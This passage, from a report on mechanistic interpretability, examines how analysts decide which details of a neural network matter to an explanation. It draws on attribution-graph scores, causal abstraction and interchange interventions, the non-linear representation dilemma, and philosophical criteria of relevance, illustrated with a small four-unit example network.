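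*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines two scores for how much the features cover. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence from input to output that flows through features. The completeness score is the fraction of the edges into the graph's nodes that come from features, weighted by influence. The paper counts only features that its method has sorted into groups. For the 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, more than a third of the influence went through error nodes.

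These scores depend on the choice of units. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs built from neurons with graphs built from transcoder features on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another did not. A graph that keeps every neuron scores exactly 1, because it involves no reconstruction and so has no error. But that graph is nearly a full trace of the computation, so a high score is impressive only if the graph is also small.

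### Weights that can change without changing the output

A direction in weight space is degenerate if moving the weights along it leaves the network's behaviour the same. In the four-unit network, we can raise h1's outgoing weight by any amount and lower h2's by the same amount without changing any score. Changing only one of these weights does change the score, because the score depends on their total but not on how it is divided between them.

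The weight from x1 into h4 is also degenerate, because h4's outgoing weight is zero. This holds only while the outgoing weight stays at zero, so two changes that are each harmless alone could be harmful together. Whether a weight is degenerate also depends on what is being explained. The decision stays the same for any outgoing weight on h3 above −1.5 and up to 0.5, but any change to that weight alters the score.

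Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy by how much room the weights have to move. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by no more than ε. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ

where C is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises by u² + v² when two weights change by u and v, λ is 1. If it rises by u² alone, so that the second weight is free, λ is ½. A lower λ therefore means more degeneracy. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes degenerate solutions as lying in broad basins, where many different settings of the weights implement a similar function. The paper argues that this freedom obscures the features a network really computes, and it proposes to use degeneracy to search for separate modules.

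The theory's predictions apply directly only at the lowest possible loss, and according to the paper, they need generalising before anyone can use them on real networks. The coefficient is also a single number, so it doesn't identify which directions are irrelevant.

Degeneracy also depends on the data, which is a more serious limit for an explanation. If x2 is 0 on every input an analyst has, h3 is always 0 and its outgoing weight appears free, because raising it from 0.1 to 3 changes no output on those inputs. But on the input (0,1), that change makes the score 3 instead of 0.1, and the decision is wrong. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) distinguishes Watanabe's original coefficient, which covers the whole data distribution, from a later version that measures degeneracy on a chosen subset. The paper's own method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, searches for directions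 that matter on some inputs but not on others. An analyst who calls such a direction noise has to specify the inputs, because on other inputs it is part of the mechanism.

### Tests that could justify the label

An analyst can first randomise the remainder by replacing everything outside the circuit with its values on other inputs, as causal scrubbing does for parts assumed not to matter. If the remainder is noise for what the analyst has chosen to explain, the behaviour should survive. It helps to do this twice, first taking the whole remainder from one other input and then taking each part from a different input. Suppose the 1,000 small connections all push the score up on half the inputs and down on the other half. Replacing them all from one input still shifts the score by 2 in one direction or the other. Replacing each from a different input makes their effects mostly cancel, so the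 typical shift is only 0.06. A large difference between the two results shows that the parts act together.

The random replacement also has to be realistic. Engels and colleagues describe work by Wes Gurnee in which autoencoder errors damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later researchers found that this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. The errors had looked special in the first comparison partly because changes in arbitrary directions affect a network's predictions unusually little.

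The second test is to try to predict the remainder on new data from, for example, the input, the circuit's own activations or earlier layers. Success shows that the remainder has structure, but not necessarily that it matters. In the four-unit network, x2 perfectly predicts what an explanation with only h1 and h2 leaves out, but that remainder never changes the decision. Failure is weaker evidence that the remainder is noise, because a better predictor might succeed. For example, a linear regression could easily miss something like the second wave in the modular-addition model, because its effect depends on a product of cosines.

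The analyst must also check rare inputs, since an average can hide failures on them. In the models that pick the largest of four numbers, the copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6. This unreliability could matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000. A random sample of 1,000 sequences would contain no such case about 87 per cent of the time.

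An analyst can search more efficiently by using the explanation to choose inputs where it might fail. For modular addition, those are the pairs for which the main signal almost disappears, and there are only 3,481 pairs, so an analyst can check them all. Nobody can check every possible input to a language model, but Engels and colleagues found that large autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones, so those tokens would be a sensible place to start.

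## Does matching a network to an algorithm settle which details matter?

To test whether a remainder is noise, we need an account of what the rest of the network does. So far, that account has mostly been a list of parts, but an analyst can instead propose an algorithm that the network carries out. If the proposal is right, anything that can vary inside the network without changing a step of the algorithm is irrelevant, at least to that algorithm.

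Causal abstraction is a theory of when a proposed match between a network and an algorithm is right. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for neural networks.

### Intervening and translating

The analyst assigns a group of the network's units to each variable in the algorithm, and decides which activations of the group stand for which value. Some units may belong to no group. The algorithm matches the network exactly if we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm:

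τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here i is an intervention on one or more whole groups, τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into an intervention on those variables.

Suppose the algorithm copies x1 into a variable A and outputs yes if A is 1. In the four-unit network, we can assign h1 and h2 to A, let (1,1) stand for A = 1 and (0,0) for A = 0, and leave out h3 and h4. On the input (1,1), setting h1 and h2 to 0 lowers the score to 0.1, which counts as a no. Setting A to 0 in the algorithm also gives a no. The network and the algorithm agree in every other case too, so the match is exact.

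Geiger and colleagues show that every translation of this kind combines three operations. Here, the analyst drops h3 and h4, merges h1 and h2 into one variable, and merges the scores 2 and 2.1 into a single value, "yes". Geiger and colleagues relate merging values to proportionality and Yablo's pigeon. The difference between 2 and 2.1 is then irrelevant, but only relative to this algorithm.

### Swapping values between inputs

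Analysts usually test a match with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose result the algorithm predicts. A post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that correctly adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers to get S, then adds the third.

For the numbers 1, 3 and 5, S (the sum of the first two) is 4 and the total is 9. For 4, 5 and 6, S is 9 and the total is 15. If we run the algorithm on 1, 3 and 5 but replace S with its value from 4, 5 and 6, we get 9 + 5 = 14. An analyst who thinks a certain hidden unit holds S can make the same swap in the network and check whether it outputs 14.

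Suppose one network has hidden units that hold x + y and z, while another has units that hold y and x + z. Both add their two units, so they give the same answer for any three numbers. Suppose we then run both with x = 1 and z = 5, but replace the first unit's value with its value from an input where x = 4 and y = 5. The first network gives 9 + 5 = 14 and the second gives 5 + 6 = 11. An algorithm that computes x + y and then adds z would give 14 after the same swap, so only the first network matches it when the first unit is assigned to x + y.

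Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. When both inputs are the same, a swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy for the four-unit network's decision over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, with different units assigned to A.

| Units assigned to A | Interchange intervention accuracy |
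|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 100% |
| h1 only | 75% |
| h3 only, or h4 only | 50% |
| All four | 100% |

Assigning only h1 to A fails whenever h2 keeps the decision at yes, so the test detects the redundancy that single ablations missed. Units that never change the decision still score 50 per cent, because in half the pairs the swap shouldn't change it. The test doesn't exclude unnecessary units, since adding h3 and h4 to the group doesn't lower the score (last row). To find the units that matter, an analyst has to look for the smallest group that passes.

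### Learning the translation

A value may be spread over several units. Suppose a third adding network has two hidden units,

p = 0.8S + 0.6z and q = −0.6S + 0.8z

and outputs 1.4p + 0.2q, which equals S + z. For 1, 3 and 5, p is 6.2 and q is 1.6. For 4, 5 and 6, they are 10.8 and −0.6. Swapping p alone gives 15.44 and swapping q alone gives 8.56, so neither unit holds S. But 0.8p − 0.6q always equals S. If we change only that combination from 4 to 9, p becomes 10.2 and q becomes −1.4, and the network outputs 14.

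Distributed alignment search finds such combinations by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many coordinates should hold the variable.
2. Pick two inputs and work out what the algorithm would output after a swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both sets of activations, copy the chosen coordinates from one to the other, rotate back, and let the later layers compute as usual.
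4. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's output more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

Training minimises the sum of −log p(y) over the pairs, where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the algorithm's output y after the swap. The network's weights stay fixed. The analyst then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that received two pairs of objects and had to say whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both contained matching objects or neither did. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two answers. Researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of individual units in the network, but they succeeded after a rotation.

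### Abstraction as an account of computation

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states need only map onto the computation's states in a way that preserves which state follows which. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore also require the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions. Their principle of "no computation without abstraction" is that a system carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after the analyst has redescribed the system in different variables.

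Their argument builds on Woodward's account of explanation. If the match holds, we can use the algorithm to correctly predict what would happen if one of its variables were different, and use the translation to work out how to make that change in the system. The match can also justify saying that a unit represents something, such as whether two faces have the same expression, because of the unit's role between input and output.

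They are inclined to treat abstraction as sufficient for carrying out an algorithm, not just necessary, but they discuss a circuit that makes this hard to accept. The circuit computes the final answer about the two pairs in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use that record. With a suitable redescription, the circuit still matches the algorithm that checks each pair in turn.

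The same thing can happen with addition. Suppose a network has a unit t = x + y + z, which it outputs, and a unit u = x + y with an outgoing weight of zero. We can redescribe the two units as S = u and w = t − u, so w equals z. To change S from 4 to 9 while w stays at 5, we have to set u to 9 and t to 14. The network then outputs 14, as predicted, and the match is perfect for any three numbers. But the output changes only because our redescription made us change t as well.

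### When any algorithm fits

Allowing a more flexible redescription makes the problem much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables, there must be countably many inputs, and each layer must keep different inputs distinct and have some activation that leads to each possible output.

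The rough reason is that if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm in place of the network. The map can recover the input, work out the values the algorithm would have computed, and select activations that lead to the required output.

They tested how far this happens in practice by training maps of different complexity. In a small network for the task with two pairs, rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network made the comparisons. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights.

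Sutter and colleagues got even stranger results with language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task of choosing between two names, which only the two largest models learn. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. With nonlinear maps, it matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly both before and throughout training.

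These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A model with random weights has no learned procedure for choosing names, so a perfect match can't be evidence that it has one. But in the task with two pairs, the match to an algorithm that first copies one of the objects stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their nonlinear map was too small for it.

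### Restricting the map and testing on new data

One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent information along directions. In the experiments with names, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Researchers have found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks, and they can't test whether larger models have them too if they allow only linear maps. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

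They also reply that the theorem is partly good news, because it shows that we could always control a network in the algorithm's terms. But we usually also want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves a task by comparing two shapes, comparing two faces and then comparing the answers, we would expect the child to manage when arrows replace the faces. A translation that works only on the inputs used to find it gives us no reason to expect the same of a network.

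Sutter and colleagues' own results support this requirement. A nonlinear map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. Requiring generalisation therefore helps exclude maps that have memorised their training examples, but it would not exclude the redescription of u and t, which is linear and works for any three numbers.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that real models have the same weakness. They combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. In one deliberately absurd test on a Pythia model with a billion weights, they learned a linear map through which the gender of the subject controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. The map worked on held-out sentences, although English verbs don't depend on gender. They also prove that this can happen with rotations, under stricter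 conditions.

The researchers found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits and carries a one to the tens if their sum is above 9. Adding 27 and 64 produces a carry, so replacing it with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not locate the carry using rotations, but they could using a slightly more flexible map. Yet when they removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that this map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent.

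Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent, so the small drop may be real. The researchers acknowledge that backup components could also have hidden a larger role. But the researchers could use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which suggests that the map had created the link between the signal and the answer. For comparison, they trained a map on a feature that the model should use, whether the subject is singular or plural. The direction that separated those inputs could line up with the one that changed the verb, whereas in the two suspect cases the directions were at right angles.

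An analyst should therefore also check whether the network uses the proposed variable when nobody intervenes. In the adding network, setting u to zero and leaving t alone is enough to check this. The output stays the same, so the network doesn't use its record of x + y.

### When two networks share an interpretation

If many algorithms can match one network, it may be easier to determine whether two networks work the same way than to say how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also measure how much two implementations of the same interpretation can differ, which indicates how much detail is irrelevant to the interpretation.

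Their test, Congruity, makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, on the assumption that this preserves the interpretation. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The more accurately a linear function can convert one set of activations into another, the closer they are. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

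Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that they had programmed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its entries, and each had 100 variants with different architectures and weights. Networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with a sorting program and a counting program averaged only 0.01. This is good evidence that the method can detect different procedures, because the researchers knew which program each network ran, and networks with the same program varied in architecture.

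They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that an analyst could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights in place of one with 2.8 billion. This evidence is weaker, because GPT-2 and Pythia models also differ in their training and design, which could affect their activations even if they chose names in the same way. The variants also depend on having the right circuit, and another analyst might find a different one. The approach doesn't avoid the problem of flexible maps either. Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a set of permitted maps and note that, if any map were permitted, almost any circuit could implement an interpretation.

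### What the match leaves open

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this does not show where the network holds the algorithm's variables. The analyst has to propose a grouping of the network's parts, which causal abstraction can then test precisely.

Whether a grouping passes also depends on the inputs. Suppose an algorithm gives the four-unit network's score as 2A and leaves out h3. It matches the network exactly if x2 is always 0. Over all four inputs, equally weighted, it is wrong by 0.05 on average and by 0.1 at worst. Geiger and colleagues allow for approximate matches, but the analyst has to decide how to measure the error, how often each intervention occurs, and whether to use the average or the worst case. With a tolerance of 0.07, the analyst can leave out h3 when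 using the average error but not when using the worst case.

These choices, together with the algorithm, the permitted maps and the range of inputs, have to come from outside the theory.

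## Can the philosophical criteria sort a network's details?

Causal abstraction tests whether a network matches an algorithm, but the analyst has to choose the algorithm, the grouping of units and the range of inputs. Philosophers devised their criteria to separate relevant causes from irrelevant ones, so the criteria might help with those choices. But each criterion resembles a procedure researchers already use, and applying it requires similar choices.

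### Criteria and procedures

The table pairs each criterion with the procedure closest to it. The pairings are an interpretation, since most of these philosophers were writing about other sciences.

| Criterion | Closest procedure | What the criterion adds | What the analyst must decide first | Where it gives no answer, or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairetic removal | Pruning until nothing more can go from a sufficient circuit | Covers every value that a removed part could take | The explanandum, the background facts, and which alternatives are alike | Removal can end with either h1 or h2 |
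| What-if questions | Activation patching | Asks for a whole pattern of dependence, not one effect | Which values and inputs to try | h3 can cause a yes only if it can take a value such as 6 |
| Proportionality | Choosing neurons, directions or other units | Prefers the variable that captures more of the dependence | Which variables to allow | A variable built to have the right effect can pass |
| Conditional irrelevance | Causal abstraction | Gives a reason to ignore what a merged variable hides | The merged variable and the permitted error | More than one merged variable may work |
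| Mutual manipulability | Changing the input and recording a component, then changing the component and recording the output | Requires evidence in both directions | Which activations count as the same kind of activity | It doesn't settle cases where the effect runs in only one direction |

Kairetic removal is stricter than the simplest kind of pruning, which sets units to zero. Suppose the four-unit network has a fifth unit, h5, that subtracts 2 from the score when it is 1, and that h5 is 0 on the input (1,1). Setting h5 to zero changes nothing, so this pruning removes it. But "h1 = 1 and h2 = 1" no longer entails a yes, because the score would be 0 or 0.1 if h5 were 1. Strevens's procedure therefore has to include the statement that h5 is 0, unless the background facts already guarantee it. Resampling could also reveal h5, but only if h5 is 1 on some other input.

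Conditional irrelevance gives the wrong result if an analyst only observes the network. In ordinary runs, once we know that h4 is 1, also knowing h1 and h2 doesn't help us predict the decision. Woodward avoids this error because his test concerns interventions. If we set h1 and h2 to 0 and leave h4 at 1, the decision changes to no.

Paired interventions can fail to separate a part that matters from one that doesn't. On (1,1), changing x1 changes both h1 and h4, but ablating either unit alone leaves the decision at yes. The effect runs in only one direction for both units, so Craver's rule doesn't settle whether either is relevant. Stimulation distinguishes them, because if x1 is 0, setting h1 to 1 produces a yes, while setting h4 to 1 does not.

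### What could cohesion mean for a network?

Strevens uses cohesion to decide which alternatives a single explanation may cover, and defines it by closeness in fundamental physics. That definition helps little with networks, which can run on physically very different hardware. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) points out that most networks run as matrix operations, with no physical part for each neuron. He treats descriptions of networks as "mechanism sketches" that deliberately omit the hardware, and considers them adequate for most explanations of how a model behaves.

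Cohesion has no established counterpart for networks, so any replacement for physical closeness is speculative. One candidate is numerical closeness, which counts two states as alike if their activations are similar, but the distance between activations depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose h1 takes the values 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, and we halve its outgoing weight. The two values of h1 are now twice as far apart, but the network gives exactly the same scores.

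A better candidate is to count two states as alike if later parts of the network respond to them in the same way. "Only h1 is 1" and "only h2 is 1" are then alike, because each adds 1 to the same total. Similarly, the duplicate token heads and induction heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit detect the repeated "John" in different ways, but both pass a signal to the S-inhibition heads. An explanation could then include the fact that some head signalled the repetition, without specifying which type.

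This standard depends on where the two routes have to meet. If they only need to lead to the same output, all causes of a "yes" count as alike, including a technician overwriting the answer. If whole processes must be alike, as Hall suggests, the two routes to the S-inhibition heads may count as different. To choose a meeting point, the analyst must already have decided which variables matter.

### Networks as mechanisms

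Some philosophers think researchers should rely less on a single criterion and more on the methods of biology. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that complex trained networks are best studied like organisms, because training organises them in ways that no programmer specified. They recommend breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions, locating the parts that perform them and, where possible, using the findings to build a working copy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also compares this work with neuroscience, but notes major differences between brains and engineered networks.

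Kästner and Crook's main example is a curve-detecting circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues found it in a group of neurons that spans five early layers and involves about 50,000 weights. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to, and traced the connections back to the input. In their account, filters for simple oriented patterns combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors.

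Olah and colleagues then tested whether the neurons detected particular curved objects rather than curves in general. With artificial images, the neurons responded to curves regardless of their colour or whether the shape was filled in. The researchers also set another network's weights by hand to follow the proposed design, and its detectors responded much like the originals. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

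They expect such work to help predict failures. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words.

The mechanist strategy combines many kinds of evidence about which parts matter, but it has no general rule for when to stop adding detail. Rabiza says explanations stop at a level that suits practical needs and the people who want the explanation. This answers the worry that every relevant part has relevant parts of its own, but it makes the stopping point depend on someone's purposes.

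Williams and colleagues accept that consequence. They argue that ideas about what makes a good explanation already influence how researchers divide a network, often implicitly. For example, researchers tend to see feature splitting in larger dictionaries as a problem because they assume there is one correct set of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which are the real parts of an animal. A broad punctuation feature and several narrow ones could likewise both be useful. However, this doesn't justify including features the network never uses, whether broad or narrow.

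### Ranking explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a way to choose between rival explanations. They cite two groups who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Their framework combines virtues from several philosophical traditions, of which they consider three especially important: simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

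log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k measures complexity.

Suppose the data are the four-unit network's decisions on all four inputs, and k counts the units that an explanation mentions. Dropping h3 and h4 improves the total, because it lowers k and every prediction stays right. Dropping h2 as well improves it further, because h1 alone predicts all four decisions. But if the data also include runs in which someone sets h1 to 0, an explanation needs h2 to predict that the network still outputs yes when x1 is 1. Whether h2 belongs in the explanation under this formula therefore depends on which experiments the analyst counts as data.

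Simplicity also has several measures, which can rank explanations differently. Suppose one dictionary of a million features describes an activation with two of them, while a dictionary of a thousand needs three. The first description uses fewer features, but it takes about 40 bits and the second about 30, because picking one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits and picking one out of a thousand takes about 10 (leaving aside how strongly each feature is active). Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring sparse autoencoders by description length, rather than by the number of active features, helped avoid unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

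Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits poorly for unification, because researchers usually explain each circuit separately even when two tasks share components. They rate compact proofs best overall. When the virtues conflict, they look for explanations that can't improve on one virtue without getting worse on another. Several explanations may meet that standard. For the four-unit network's score, an explanation with h1 and h2 is simpler, while one that adds h3 is more accurate, so neither is better on both counts.

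### The shortest explanation that is faithful enough

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity into a rule. Ayonrinde is one of the co-authors. They divide the cost of describing what a network does into two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

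The analyst sets a limit on the error and then looks for the shortest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the total. The limit applies to each component that the explanation describes, as well as to the final output. This excludes explanations whose errors in two components cancel out, and empty ones that call each component "a mathematical function".

An analyst can shorten an explanation by restructuring the network into simpler parts that compute the same thing. In the four-unit network, for example, a single part that computes 2·x1 can replace h1, h2 and h4 without changing any score.

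Shorter descriptions aren't always easier to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues also split the length of an explanation into two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the components and their connections, which depends only on the model. The second is the number needed to relate the components to human concepts, which depends on the reader. Restructuring improves an explanation only if it shortens the first part by at least as much as it lengthens the second. A change that removes 50 bits from the first part is worthwhile for a reader who needs 20 extra bits to make sense of the new components, but not for a reader who needs 80.

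How easily people can understand a model is hard to measure, so Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to components that people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones. Restructuring a model to shorten its description is guaranteed to improve the explanation only if the code ranks models by how easily people understand them.

The suggestion draws on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the general algorithms networks learn. Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version, which covers only most of a model's important behaviour, and point out that their formal results don't require it to be true.

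Compression removes irrelevant details such as h4, but it can also remove redundancy that matters. The restructured network gives the right score on every input, yet it has no separate h1 and h2, so an engineer can't use it to predict what would happen if one of them failed. To allow that prediction, the analyst has to include failures among the cases that the explanation must reproduce.

### If different parts can do the same job

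An explanation that names particular parts may seem arbitrary, and may seem to explain little about the behaviour in general, if other parts could have done the same job. Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if very different physical systems can have it. Creatures with very different brains might all feel pain, for example. Networks can also produce the same behaviour in different ways. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges copied words about equally well, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small network.

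The objection is weak against explanations of a single output. In the rewired four-unit network, h1 is still the cause of the yes on (1,1), even though h2 was a backup. The objection is harder to answer when an explanation has to cover many inputs or many models.

Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same when the parts change. They cite studies in which circuits' components changed across training, tasks and model sizes, but their algorithms stayed relatively consistent. Separately trained sparse autoencoders may also find different individual features within the same larger subspace. An explanation can then leave out the individual components because experiments show that the mechanism stays the same when they vary.

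Establishing that a mechanism stays the same takes more than finding the parts that matter. Hu and colleagues want researchers to work out how the parts depend on one another, and describe an experiment on mice that did so. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, the activity of neurons in both hemispheres of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The comparison showed that the hemispheres are partly redundant and that one can restore the other's activity.

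Kästner and Crook add a reason to expect similar mechanisms in different models. They cite a principle from Cao and Yamins, which implies that systems able to do a complex task efficiently should come to work in similar ways. Insights about one language model might then apply to others. Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms for XOR fitted the same small network perfectly, which is a reason not to rely on this. But XOR is a very simple task, so it is a poor test of a principle about complex ones.

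### Explaining by overall structure

A more radical response is to stop looking for parts. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that large networks may not divide usefully into separate components, because what each one does depends on so many others. Some explanations could instead appeal to overall structure, such as the pattern of connections or the shape of the data. Rabiza follows the philosopher Daniel Kostić in requiring that the outcome would have been different if the structure had been different, since a correlation between them is not enough.

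Rabiza's simplest example comes from Olah's earlier work. A network has to separate numbers between −1/3 and 1/3 from numbers on either side, which lie between −1 and −2/3 or between 2/3 and 1. A unit whose activation always rises with its input can divide the line at only one point, so a network with one hidden unit per layer will fail however many layers it has. With two units, the network can divide the line at −1/2 and 1/2 and classify every number correctly.

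This explanation leaves out the weights, and adding them wouldn't improve it, because a network with one hidden unit per layer fails whatever its weights are. In Woodward's terms, the weights are conditionally irrelevant to the failure. But a network with two hidden units would classify the data correctly only with suitable weights, although Rabiza states the contrast as if two units were enough.

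The example doesn't show that structure can replace mechanisms. Adding a hidden unit is an ordinary intervention on a part, and Rabiza notes that the structure and the causal organisation coincide in such a small network. He also acknowledges the limits of other cases. To explain a prediction from a graph, such as which sport someone will take up given their friendships, some methods remove links and check that the prediction changes. But a study that related the shape of people's faces to a model's emotion labels found only correlations. Another method mapped how a classifier groups documents, which helped researchers see where errors were common, but it didn't test what would change them.

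Kästner and Crook are more optimistic about dividing up large networks. Many patterns in these networks recur, so researchers don't have to study every weight separately. InceptionV1, for example, has curve detectors that differ mainly in the orientation of the curve. Kästner and Crook think networks can be divided into parts to different degrees, and that researchers can find out how far only by trying.

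### Three verdicts on the curve circuit

The curve circuit can help us decide whether the criteria sort a network's details objectively, only relative to a stated question and set of variables, or not at all. Kästner and Crook don't use their example for this purpose, so the analysis is this report's own.

Some evidence supports the objective verdict. Anyone can check whether the detectors respond to curves of every colour, and the hand-built network shows that detecting curves doesn't require the exact weights that training produced. But its responses were very similar to the originals, not identical, so explaining a detector's exact activation on a particular photograph requires the trained weights. The criteria therefore can't classify those weights as relevant or irrelevant until someone chooses what to explain.

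The criteria can sort some of a network's details. There is some reason to doubt this, because many explanations fit the XOR network and there is no clear notion of cohesion. But the experiments with artificial images ruled out a plausible rival explanation, that the neurons detect particular curved objects, and found that colour makes no difference to whether they respond. These results narrowed the choice of explanations for the circuit, even if several remain.

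The relative verdict remains, and it is the closest to how some philosophers treat explanation in neuroscience. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue that the question of whether deep neural networks (DNNs) explain how the brain processes what we see is badly posed until researchers say what they mean by an explanation and what they want to explain. Two scientists who disagree about whether a model explains the visual system can both be right if they are asking different questions.

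The steps from lines to curves are central to explaining how InceptionV1 detects curves. They also help explain why one detector had a certain activation, but that explanation needs the weights too. Explaining why the network gave a photograph a certain label requires a further experiment, because a neuron can reliably detect curves without affecting a particular label.

The analyst also has to choose the variables. Detectors for different orientations can share one explanation if the variables are families of neurons, but each detector needs its own if the variables are individual neurons, and then a slight difference between two detectors may matter. The analyst has to state the tolerance too, because the amount of error they accept can determine whether the hand-built network counts as "much like the originals".

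Even then, the criteria may allow more than one answer. Suppose two line detectors feed a curve detector, and either is enough to activate it. As with h1 and h2, the removal procedure could keep either detector and discard the other. An analyst who reported only the one that was kept could wrongly suggest that the curve detector depends on it alone.
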